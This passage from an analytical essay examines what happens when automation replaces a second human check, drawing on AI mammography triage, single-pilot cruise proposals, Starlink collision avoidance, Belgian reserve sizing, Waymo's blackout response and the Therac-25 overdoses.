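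The clinics could detect this fault much sooner by counting top scores. An average of about ten women a day in the AI group would get one. A day with none would happen by chance only about once in 22,000 days, so staff could notice the fault within a day and return every woman to double reading. Counting would not reveal a subtler fault that gave the usual number of top scores to the wrong women.

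A permanent blind spot is harder to find. The AI might give low scores to an unusual type of tumour that makes up 2% of cancers. The AI group would contain about eight of these tumours. If the lone readers missed four that a second reader would have found, chance differences would again hide the effect. A programme that screened a million women a year with the same software would miss about 75 more cancers every year. Radiologists have blind spots too, and some are common to many of them, but others vary between clinics because the clinics employ different radiologists.

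MASAI also could not show what happens when a clinic uses a different scanner. The trial used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening*.

MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, more women with cancer would have two readers, so the update looks like an improvement. But it would also change who gets a second check without anyone changing the rule, and a worse update could do the same.

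Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have had only one reader. A second reader could not have found all of these, since some were probably not yet visible. The comparison doesn't measure drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as equipment or patients change while the software stays the same.

Reliance on the AI could also weaken the remaining check. A radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully and then tend to miss the same cancers as the AI. The trial's results include any such effect among its own readers, but not the effects of reliance that develops over many years. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is studying the question. The researchers are running the AI on images from the group without AI to compare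 how radiologists read similar images with and without a score. They are also checking which interval cancers were visible in retrospect.

### The proposal for one pilot in cruise

European rules require two pilots on airliners. On long flights, airlines often carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots needed. They argue that cockpit automation is already good enough to allow this for long periods, if manufacturers add further systems and airlines add procedures and training.

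Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under European guidance, one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to recover. The researchers who studied the proposal assumed periods of up to 150 minutes, including the time to wake and recover. According to the manufacturers, such a period could begin only if the autopilot was engaged, there were no serious failures, and no bad weather or other trouble was expected. If any of these conditions changed, the lone pilot would wake the other.

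The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether having one pilot at the controls could be as safe as having two. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the companies consulted, along with international and European pilots' associations.

The *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers about two dozen scenarios, such as an engine failure, a sick passenger or an unexpected loss of height. For each, the researchers described what two pilots do today and asked what could replace the one who is asleep. They often could not judge the replacement because the manufacturers had not provided details of their planned systems. In practice, they compared two pilots with one pilot in roughly today's cockpit.

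Two simulator experiments provided evidence on how pilots would cope. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the first, and *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the second.

| | Airbus A320 simulator | Airbus A350 simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 crews (10 pilots) | 9 crews (18 pilots) |
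| Flying alone | Captain | The other crew member, usually a first officer |
| Resting pilot | Slept in the cockpit seat | Waited outside the simulator, awake |
| Emergency | Engine fire | A passenger's heart attack; on another flight, failure of two hydraulic systems |
| Main measurements | Fatigue, sleep, speed of response | Workload, awareness of the situation, decisions |

Neither experiment could measure accident rates. The A350 runs ended once the crews had decided where to land. Even if all 18 runs had continued to a safe landing, they would have ruled out only a crash rate above about one in six such emergencies, by the 3/p rule. Niedermeier and Buch say that their experiment could reveal hazards but not how likely they are.

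### Protection against the other pilot's failure

If a pilot collapses, falls asleep or becomes confused, a second pilot can notice and take over. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and each time the other pilot landed the aircraft safely. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

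The contrast exaggerates the risk of the manufacturers' proposal. Accident data probably leave out lone pilots who recovered without crashing. The proposal also keeps a second pilot on board, and the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady while that pilot wakes up.

Sudden medical incapacity is very rare, at about 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours, but milder impairment is far more common. European pilots in one survey reported noticing a colleague impaired about twice per 1,000 flight hours, often from fatigue. At that rate, impairment would occur in about one of every 200 periods when a pilot is alone for two and a half hours. The survey did not define impairment precisely and could not count cases that no colleague noticed.

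Flying alone may make fatigue worse. In the A320 experiment, four of the five lone pilots reported high fatigue, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. But the pilots had slept only three to four hours before arriving at 3 a.m., and they were not allowed coffee. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake throughout, so Fischer and colleagues could not tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

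The manufacturers plan to fit systems that monitor the pilot. In an earlier simulation, fellow pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacity. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could match a colleague, who notices odd remarks, sweating or a change of skin colour and can ask what is wrong. One manufacturer suggested regular visits by cabin crew. If they visited every 15 minutes, an incapacitated pilot would wait about seven and a half minutes on average for the next visit. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

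A delay of a few minutes may be tolerable in cruise while the autopilot is working. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, is a larger problem because it can impair a pilot's thinking for up to 35 minutes. Both pilots may therefore be impaired at once, one by a long spell alone and the other by having just woken. Healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average, so the lone pilot may have to leave the seat before the other has recovered.

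### Protection against the machine's failure

Even a perfect detector of drowsy pilots would not replace what a second pilot does when equipment fails. One pilot can fly while the other works through a checklist, and each can check the other's actions before they become irreversible.

In the A320 experiment, lone pilots woke their colleagues because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The three crews with a newly woken pilot took 1.0 minute on average to press the fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for two crews whose rest had ended long before. This result is only partly reassuring, because the woken pilots had already been awake for about four minutes, and those with usable sleep recordings had woken from light sleep. Even so, one of the three judged himself unfit to act, and the captain did both pilots' tasks.

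In the A350 experiment, lone pilots found a technical failure much more demanding than a medical emergency. On a scale from 0 to 10, their median rating for mental demand was 3.0 for the medical emergency and 7.9 for the hydraulic failures, which two pilots rated 10. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because another alarm sounded. But all nine switched off the correct hydraulic pumps, and several participants said the A350's automation made the situation manageable.

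That praise depends heavily on the autopilot having kept working after both hydraulic systems failed. Pilots said the task would have been very hard by hand. The aircraft also identified the failures clearly. The experiment did not include a false position that triggers no alarm, such as one caused by spoofed satellite signals. In that case, a second person's doubt might be the only warning.

Lone pilots' decision-making suffered more than their checklist work. In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot began to divert before the captain was back on duty, and four of those crews later chose a different airport. One pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that it was closed, and recognised his mistake while briefing the captain. Other pilots put off the decision. One, with two failed hydraulic systems, kept flying towards Iceland and away from airports in Britain while he waited for the captain.

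Some emergencies disable the machine and the people together. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without an oxygen mask can think clearly for roughly 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Zon and Roelen could not say whether this is feasible. The calculation that makes two pilots look safe assumes that they seldom fail at once, which doesn't hold in this case.

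Waking the second pilot is a form of reversion, and people may hesitate to do it. In the medical emergency, five of the nine lone pilots called the captain only after the final message, which said the passenger had had a heart attack. Participants said it would be embarrassing to wake a captain for nothing. They also feared that if airlines planned longer flights around these rest periods, ending one early could leave the crew without enough legal working time to reach the destination.

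The procedure barred the captains from helping for 15 minutes after the call, but they broke this rule in 11 of the 18 runs. Without this help, the lone pilots' workload would have been higher. If the captains had really been asleep, their help might have been worse than none.

### The June 2025 conclusion

The researchers concluded in June 2025 that nobody could currently show that flying with one pilot in cruise was as safe as flying with two. The main gaps they named were detecting incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia. Their conclusion doesn't show that the proposal is dangerous, because small experiments and missing details from manufacturers would have made equal safety hard to demonstrate even for a good system.

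EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits and said that removing a pilot would first require further research and new technology. Gilbert described this as a pause in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefit on flights with two pilots before it considers removing one.

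The manufacturers' main answer to the safety concerns was future equipment. They told the researchers that aircraft designed for lone pilots would monitor the pilot and support the handover after a rest. They gave no technical details, so this promise is not evidence that present cockpits are safe with one pilot.

The pilots' side raises medical objections as well as objections to the current equipment. Simons and Maher (2025), in a medical paper hosted by the US pilots' union ALPA, treat the two-pilot cockpit as a main safeguard against medical risk. They argue that authorities would need a new way to assess pilots' fitness if the second pilot were removed. They also reject evidence from today's long flights because it cannot predict boredom and sleep inertia in a pilot who is alone at the controls. That criticism is fair, though unions also have an interest in protecting jobs, and manufacturers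 have an interest in selling aircraft.

### Why the two programmes reached different answers

A machine that replaces the second person has to at least match that person's record. In MASAI, two radiologists without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers, so there was plenty of room for improvement. In the US data, the second airline pilot rescued all 51 flights, so a replacement can hardly do better and could easily do worse.

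How often failures occur also determines what a trial can measure. MASAI recorded about 175 interval cancers, but an airline trial would need about 22 million hours of one pilot flying alone, or nearly nine million rest periods, to expect one case of sudden medical incapacity. Catastrophes that combine a human failure with a mechanical one would take far longer to appear.

The two programmes also applied different standards of proof. The Swedish researchers had to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. MASAI would have failed if they had needed to rule out any increase, since its results are compatible with an 18% increase. The European researchers had to show equal safety with no numerical tolerance. The proposal would still have failed with a tolerance, because tests on a few simulator crews could not have ruled out even a doubling of the accident rate.

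Both arrangements keep the second person for the riskier cases, but the AI in MASAI can identify those cases beforehand. It scores each image before anyone decides how many radiologists should read it, and a second radiologist can still look at it later. In the cockpit, one pilot starts flying alone while the other rests, at a time when everything seems normal, and learns that the flight is risky only when something breaks. The resting pilot may then need half an hour to become fully alert.

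EASA's plan to test monitoring equipment while both pilots are awake would help with the more frequent failures. At the survey's rate, a million flight hours would include about 2,000 cases of mild impairment, enough to compare the equipment with a human colleague without having to rely on it. The same flights would provide much less evidence about how one pilot copes when the automation fails, because the second pilot would be there to help.

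## Operating records from satellites, power grids and robotaxis

EASA can keep both pilots on duty while it tests new cockpit equipment. Satellite operators and robotaxi companies have less choice about relying on automation, because the largest fleets are now too big for people to control each satellite or car. Belgium's grid operator has tested an algorithm that decides how much backup power to buy. Such automation can work well on ordinary days but leave too small a margin for the rare day when it fails, or needs help, everywhere at once.

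### How satellites avoid each other

Satellites in low Earth orbit circle the planet about every 90 minutes and cross paths at around 10 kilometres per second. Tracking networks predict close approaches, and if the calculated chance of a collision is too high, the operator fires a satellite's thrusters to shift its orbit slightly. For decades the main safety margin was the emptiness of space, which gave people plenty of time to act, although nobody had sized it to allow for human error.

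People still do much of the work of avoiding satellite collisions. In 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a SpaceX satellite and described avoidance between two working satellites as largely manual. According to *Collision avoidance*, a 2026 overview from Germany's aerospace centre, DLR, many organisations still rely on on-call staff to start a manoeuvre.

SpaceX automated collision avoidance for Starlink, its internet network, which now has more than 10,000 satellites. The company sends each satellite data about nearby objects, and software on board determines whether to move. The Space Review reported in 2019 that controllers on the ground double-checked these decisions. Checking each one would now be a huge task. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that its satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or one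 every 76 seconds.

Automation has also let SpaceX keep a much larger safety margin in each encounter. The company says the industry standard is to dodge when the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, whereas its satellites dodge at 3 in 10 million. If 10,000 encounters each fell just below the threshold and no satellite moved, about one collision would be expected under the industry standard, compared with 0.003 under SpaceX's. A team of people on call could hardly handle all the extra manoeuvres that the lower threshold requires.

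De Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, points out that SpaceX lowered its threshold for manoeuvring as the number of manoeuvres rose, so the increase doesn't measure how much more crowded the orbits have become. Some manoeuvres are also unnecessary, because air drag changes with space weather and makes predicted paths unreliable. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an association for space safety, says satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and wasting fuel.

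He was speaking to Pultarova (2026), whose *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* also reports a warning from Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham. Lewis says that a dodging manoeuvre reduces the chance of a collision to about one in a million, which is negligible for one manoeuvre but not for a million. Over a million manoeuvres, the chance of at least one collision is 63%. Starlink could reach that total by June 2027 and may make more than a million manoeuvres a year by 2030.

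Lewis's round figure is higher than the threshold at which Starlink satellites now dodge, so it may overstate the risk that remains after a dodge. But even if each dodge left a risk of 3 in 10 million, a million dodges would carry a 26% chance of at least one collision, which is still high given that each encounter looks safe on its own.

### What the CRASH Clock measures

These estimates assume that satellites keep manoeuvring to avoid collisions. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) estimated how soon two objects would collide if all manoeuvring stopped. They called this interval the CRASH Clock, short for Collision Realization And Significant Harm.

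The method needs only the public catalogue of tracked objects. The researchers divide low Earth orbit into shells one kilometre thick and calculate the density of satellites, rocket bodies and debris in each. For every combination of two types of object, the collision rate in a shell is

rate = density of type 1 × density of type 2 × collision area × relative speed × volume of shell

The total rate is the sum of the rates for all combinations and shells, and the clock is 1 divided by that total. At 0.2 collisions a day, for example, the clock is five days.

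The collision area describes how close two objects must pass to touch. The first version of the paper used 300 square metres for two satellites and 79 for a satellite and a piece of debris, both given as approximate values. The clock is inversely proportional to these areas, so if the true areas were a quarter of those assumed, a clock of 5.5 days would read 22 days.

The first version gave a clock of 2.8 days for June 2025 and 121 days for January 2018. The current figures for the same dates are 5.5 and 164 days because the calculation was revised. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock*, the official page for the measure, attributes the revision to feedback from the community.

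Double counting probably explains much of the difference for 2025. The first version's formula for encounters between satellites multiplies their density by itself, which counts each encounter twice. Halving the rate would turn 2.8 days into 5.6. The formula's rate also appears too high compared with the researchers' own simulation, which followed the actual orbits and produced an approach within one kilometre every 44 seconds, not every 20. But the 2018 figure rose by only 36%, so double counting every kind of pair cannot be the whole explanation.

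The clock has since fallen further. It was at 6.8 days at the start of both 2024 and 2025, 3.8 in January 2026 and 3.0 in March. FOD News' *New Peer-Reviewed Study Puts CRASH Clock LEO Collision Risk at 2.5 Days*, which reports the paper's publication in *Acta Astronautica* in July 2026, gives 2.5 days for 4 May. This figure isn't directly comparable with the original 2.8 days, which came from an earlier method. By the revised method, the clock more than halved in eleven months. In The Conversation's *crash clock measures chance of satellite collisions* (2026), the clock's creators say that companies and governments now launch about 100 satellites a week.

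A clock of 2.5 days is an average, and the first collision could come much sooner or later. If collisions occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one during a stoppage is:

| Length of stoppage | January 2018 (164 days) | June 2025 (5.5 days) | May 2026 (2.5 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.03% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 1 day | 0.6% | 17% | 33% |
| 3 days | 1.8% | 42% | 70% |

These figures are for one collision anywhere in low Earth orbit. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* presented the 17% as the risk to the average satellite, which would mean well over a thousand satellites in danger each day.

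The table shows how much the time available for recovery has shrunk. Losing control for three days carried little risk of a collision in 2018 but would probably lead to one now. Aaron Rosengren, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, who did not work on the paper, told Scientific American that the trend matters more than the exact number. That seems right, since a fourfold error in the collision areas would change every value but hardly affect the ratio between 2018 and 2026.

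Several simplifications affect the number. The formula treats objects as randomly scattered within each shell, although a constellation's satellites fly in a pattern that keeps them apart. The simulation with real orbits agreed with the formula to within a factor of two, but it left out air drag. The clock also excludes objects too small to track. DLR estimates that there are more than a million pieces of debris larger than one centimetre, while the catalogues list about 40,000 objects, so damaging collisions could begin earlier than the clock indicates.

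The clock also does not predict Kessler syndrome, a runaway chain of collisions that would take decades or centuries to develop. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Satellites would keep operating, but with more debris around them.

### What could stop the dodging

A complete stoppage has never happened, so there is no operating record of one, but a faulty update at SpaceX alone could be nearly as serious. In the first version of the paper, the clock was 2.8 days for collisions among all objects and 3.3 days for those involving a Starlink satellite, so Starlink was involved in about 85% of the expected collisions. If Starlink satellites were disabled, other companies' satellites could still move out of the way, but the Starlink satellites and debris could not.

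The 2019 encounter between a SpaceX satellite and ESA's Aeolus shows how a second operator can help. According to Thiele and colleagues, a bug in SpaceX's alert system kept the company from seeing that the collision risk had increased. SpaceX had also switched off automatic avoidance on its satellite, because it used the system only in operational orbits. ESA had its own staff and calculation, and it moved Aeolus. If both satellites had belonged to SpaceX, the same bug could have affected both.

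SpaceX now builds this kind of backup into some agreements. When another company's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, that company is responsible for acting first. SpaceX takes over nearer the closest approach and can still move its own satellite if the other company hasn't done enough. Outside such agreements, other operators usually don't move their satellites to avoid Starlink's, and did so fewer than 20 times in six months.

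Two operators can also fail together if they rely on the same bad data. SpaceX complains that some companies publish no predicted paths for their satellites, or publish impossible ones. After a launch, it can take between a day and several weeks for new satellites to appear in the catalogue and for screening to begin, and an automated system cannot avoid a satellite that is missing from its data, however fast it reacts.

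A solar storm can make every operator's predictions less accurate at once, because it makes the upper atmosphere swell, which increases drag and pulls satellites off their predicted paths. During a storm in May 2024 and the days that followed, more than half of all satellites manoeuvred. Thiele and colleagues note that position errors in such conditions can reach several kilometres, and each manoeuvre makes a satellite's future path more uncertain. Like satellite-navigation interference over the Atlantic, a storm can therefore degrade many systems while each one appears to be working.

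No major collision between satellites followed, which is reassuring about storms of that size, but the storm of 1859 was at least twice as intense. A storm like the one in 1859 could disrupt collision avoidance for longer than 2.5 days, the average time to a collision when satellites can't avoid each other.

Restoring the old margin after a failure is especially difficult in orbit. Air traffic controllers can send an aircraft to another level and eventually land it, but 10,000 satellites cannot land or quickly spread out. Lewis thinks the safe approach is to give each constellation its own range of altitudes. This would restore some of the margin before a failure, but the first company to occupy an altitude would keep everyone else out. Sgobba wants regulators to ask for the expected number of manoeuvres before they approve a constellation, because doubling the satellites in a shell roughly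 quadruples the pairs that could meet.

### Belgium's power reserve

Grid operators have to keep supply and demand equal at every moment. They pay power plants to stand ready to raise output, and large customers to stand ready to cut consumption, in case a plant fails or the wind drops unexpectedly. Too little of this reserve may force operators to cut off customers, while too much wastes money.

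Elia, the Belgian grid operator, used to set its operating reserve once a year. It simulated a year's forecasting errors and plant failures, then chose a reserve large enough to cover the shortfall 99.9% of the time, leaving about nine hours a year uncovered. *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves* (De Vos, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) explains that operators originally chose fixed reserves because equipment failures were the main risk and a fixed amount was simple to apply. Human error had little to do with that choice, so a better forecaster removes only part of the reason for the reserve.

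A fixed reserve suits plant failures, which are about equally likely on any day, but it suits wind and solar power less well. If forecasters expect almost no wind, wind farms cannot fall far short of the forecast, so Elia needs less reserve against a shortage. On a very windy day, they may fall much further short.

De Vos and colleagues, most of them from Elia and a consulting company, tested two machine-learning methods that set the reserve a day ahead for each four-hour period. The k-nearest neighbours method finds past periods with similar forecasts of wind, sun and demand and looks at the imbalances that occurred. The k-means method sorts past periods into groups with similar conditions and estimates the risk for each group. Both then add the risk of plant failures, accounting for which plants are down for maintenance.

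The researchers trained the methods on 18 months of data and tested them on the following 12, adjusted to represent the Belgian grid in 2020.

| | Fixed for the year | k-means | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reserve against a shortage | 1,417 MW | 1,365 MW | 1,353 MW |
| Range | None | 1,270–1,616 MW | 1,208–1,616 MW |
| Average reserve against a surplus | 1,251 MW | 1,204 MW | 1,205 MW |
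| Range | None | 794–1,593 MW | 698–1,693 MW |
| Share of time covered | 99.93% | 99.90% | 99.89% |

On average, the daily methods required 52 to 64 megawatts less reserve to cover a shortage and 46 to 47 megawatts less to cover a surplus, a reduction of about 4%. De Vos and colleagues estimated that k-means and k-nearest neighbours would save €2.5 million to €3 million a year, before running costs of roughly €1 million. Elia spent about €70 million on reserves in 2017.

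Part of the small overall saving comes from giving up protection beyond the target. The fixed reserve left about six hours a year uncovered, and the daily methods left nine to ten. The daily methods also spread the risk more evenly. K-means moved reserve from calm days to risky ones, so during the fifth of the year with the highest needs it covered 99.89% of the time, compared with 99.86% for the fixed reserve. During the fifth with the lowest needs, k-means covered 99.91% and the fixed reserve 99.96%.

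These differences are tiny for a one-year test. Coverage of 99.93% and 99.90% differs by less than three hours a year, which one badly forecast afternoon could produce. De Vos and colleagues therefore lowered the target to as little as 99%, so that shortfalls were common enough to compare. The daily method's advantage in risky periods then became clearer. This is good evidence that the algorithm identifies ordinary risky days, but weaker evidence of how it handles the extreme events that a 99.9% target is meant to cover.

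### The floor under the algorithm

European rules also set a minimum reserve that doesn't depend on forecasts. It must be at least as large as the most serious single failure, which in Belgium meant the loss of a nuclear unit of about 1,000 megawatts. Even if the algorithm wrongly predicted a calm day, Elia would have enough reserve to replace that unit. For a surplus of power, the most serious failure was the loss of the undersea cable to Britain while it was exporting. When the cable was importing, the reserve for surpluses could safely fall below 1,000 megawatts.

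The floor covers only one failure at a time. The simulation can include two, but it assumes that plants fail independently. The beta-factor model shows that this assumption can make joint failures look far too rare. If a design fault shut down two nuclear units on the same day, Belgium would lose about 2,000 megawatts, more than the highest reserve in the table. The old yearly method would not have covered that loss either.

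Unfamiliar conditions, such as the solar eclipse De Vos and colleagues mention, are a particular problem for a method that learns from similar days. The k-nearest-neighbours method always finds the most similar periods in its records, even if none of them is very similar. Staff can raise the reserve by hand before an eclipse because it is predictable, but they cannot do that for a new kind of disturbance.

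If the algorithm fails, Elia can go back to a fixed amount of capacity much more easily than a satellite company can spread out its satellites. But the old yearly figure of 1,417 megawatts could be too low on a risky day, since the algorithm set the requirement at 1,616 on some days. A safer fallback is the highest amount the algorithm normally sets, which costs little if failures are rare. Power companies must still have that much capacity to sell, though, and they may stop maintaining plants that Elia seldom pays for.

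Elia planned to introduce daily sizing gradually in 2019 and 2020. It considered starting with a simpler method that adjusts only for expected plant failures, and wanted to test machine learning for at least a year. The megawatt savings come from simulations with past data, which cannot capture how companies respond when Elia's needs change every day. In operation, the most important comparison would be between the reserve bought and the reserve needed on the worst few days of each year.

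### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes send a request for staff to confirm that their choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests surged. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

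The confirmation is a second check, and the staff who provide it are reserve capacity for the whole fleet. An ordinary taxi driver handles a dark traffic light without waiting for anyone else. Waymo replaced those drivers with software and a much smaller group of people, which works well as long as few cars need help at once.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute. If the requests are independent, about ten arrive each minute, and more than 20 arrive only about once in 700 minutes. Twenty helpers who each answer one request a minute would therefore be enough in nearly every minute. But if a power outage makes 30% of the cars ask at once, those helpers would need 15 minutes to answer the 300 requests, even if no more arrived.

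More requests arrive because cars that get an answer soon reach another dark traffic light. If every moving car has a 30% chance of asking for help each minute, the queue grows until about 930 cars are waiting and only 67 are moving. Those 67 cars make about 20 requests a minute, which is all the helpers can answer. The average wait is then about 47 minutes, even if each car's software is working exactly as designed.

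Doubling the staff to 40, or halving the chance that a car asks for help, would barely help, because about 870 cars would still be waiting. To prevent the queue with 20 helpers, the company would have to cut that chance from 30% to below 2%. To answer every request immediately, it would need 300 helpers, and about 290 of them would be idle in a normal minute.

This mistake becomes easier to miss as the fleet grows, because independent requests average out better and the company needs fewer helpers for each car. The table shows how many helpers are enough for at least 99.8% of ordinary minutes.

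| Cars | Usual requests per minute | Helpers needed on ordinary days | Helpers per 100 cars | Requests if 30% ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 3,000 |

The surge is six times what the helpers can handle in a minute with 100 cars, and 23 times what they can handle with 10,000. A manager who has watched the service run smoothly as it grew would have good statistical grounds for cutting helpers per car, but each cut would make a blackout harder to manage. Waymo says its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked during smaller outages.

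### Waymo's changes

As the blackout continued, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. In the example, 20 helpers could support only 67 moving cars, so taking most of a fleet off the road is a sensible form of reversion. This works best if the company starts early, while cars can still reach a parking space.

Waymo also began sending the fleet information about regional outages, so that cars can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It promised to improve its emergency procedures, continue coordinating with the city, and update its training for firefighters and police.

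In its account, Waymo does not say how many cars stopped, how long they waited, or how many people were answering requests. It also gives no number of failures to compare with the 7,000 crossings. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. That is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised people to stay home, but the company has an obvious interest in this explanation.

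If cars ask for help less often, they will wait less often. This addresses the cause of the surge more directly than hiring a few more helpers would, but it also removes a second check under unusual conditions. If the software misjudges some kind of dark intersection, such as one where a police officer is waving traffic through, all the cars may make the same error with nobody to catch it. Waymo could test for this by having staff review a sample of crossings afterwards, when a slow answer no longer holds up traffic.

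A company could also cap the number of cars on the road at the number its helpers could support in a blackout. With 20 helpers and a 30% chance that a car asks for help, the cap is 67 cars. If better software cut that chance to 5%, the cap would be 400. The company would then have to measure how often cars ask for help when the lights are out.

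## Accident investigations where software had replaced a physical safeguard

Nobody can predict how many mistakes will get through if Waymo's cars ask staff for help less often. Accident investigators sometimes learn what a safeguard was catching, but only after someone has removed it. They have learned this from accidents involving a radiation machine in North America and new train signalling in Singapore and Hong Kong. None of the software was AI, and the older safeguards protected mainly against faulty equipment, not slow or careless people.

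### How the Therac-25 overdosed patients

Radiotherapy machines called linear accelerators can treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, the machine fires the electrons at a metal target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbs so much of the beam that the electron current has to be about 100 times as strong as in electron treatment. If an electron beam that strong reaches a patient without the target and filter in the way, the dose is enormous.

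Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* describes how Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) guarded against running the beam without the right equipment in its path. A turntable moved the equipment into place: a target and filter for X-rays, a set of magnets to spread the beam for electron treatment, or a mirror for positioning the patient with the beam off. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that blocked it unless the equipment was in place. For the Therac-25, on sale from late 1982, AECL decided not to duplicate all this hardware and relied on software for much of the checking.

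AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures in that time, the 3/p rule would support only the claim that the software failed less than about once in 900 hours.

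Eleven hospitals installed the machine, and six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. A normal treatment delivers about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Software fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Unknown | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Unknown | Severe hip damage; died of cancer |
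| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | No estimate | Unknown | Scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Editing | Died after five months |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Editing | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Counter | Died after three months, already terminally ill |

In Tyler, the operator typed X for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed the entry to E for electrons. She typed quickly and finished within the eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets. The program checked for changes only at the start of that period, so the turntable moved to the position for electron treatment while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software did not check that the two matched.

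The screen then showed that the first Tyler patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested. The overdose had overwhelmed the detectors that should have revealed it, so they gave a low reading. The operator, who was used to harmless stops, pressed a key to proceed, and the machine fired again. A therapist at another clinic reported that low-dose alarms occurred about 40 times on some days.

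AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, told them to type faster. Hager had worked out the sequence of keystrokes with the operator and needed practice before he could trigger the fault at will.

The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. While the machine waited for the operator, the program repeatedly ran a setup routine that added one to a counter on each pass. Any nonzero value triggered a check of the turntable. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command during one of these passes, with the turntable still in the mirror position, and the beam came on at full energy.

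### The same fault in the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, looked for the editing fault in the centre's Therac-20. The machine had been blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers ever since the centre acquired it. This could happen three times a week when a new class of students started using it, and then not for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries set off the same software fault as in Tyler. The fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

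Comparing the two machines comes close to an experiment on what the removed hardware had been doing. Both had the editing fault, but it injured nobody on the machine with independent circuits. The machines differed in other ways, but Leveson and Turner attribute the lack of injuries to those circuits. The comparison covers only the editing fault, and nobody established what caused the first three overdoses.

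The Therac-20's protective circuits also hid the software fault, because a technician who resets a breaker has little reason to suspect the program. AECL reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. Any safety record those routines had on the Therac-20 depended on the hardware as well as the software.

### The hardware that AECL added

Hospitals and regulators asked for an independent safeguard on the Therac-25 well before the deaths in Tyler. After the Hamilton overdose, a consultant recommended a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one in November 1985. AECL did not install one at the time. It could not reproduce the failure but suspected a faulty switch, so it redesigned the switches. It then told hospitals that the change had made the machine at least 100,000 times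 as safe. The medical physicist in Yakima later wrote that staff there had dismissed the possibility of an overdose partly because of this figure.

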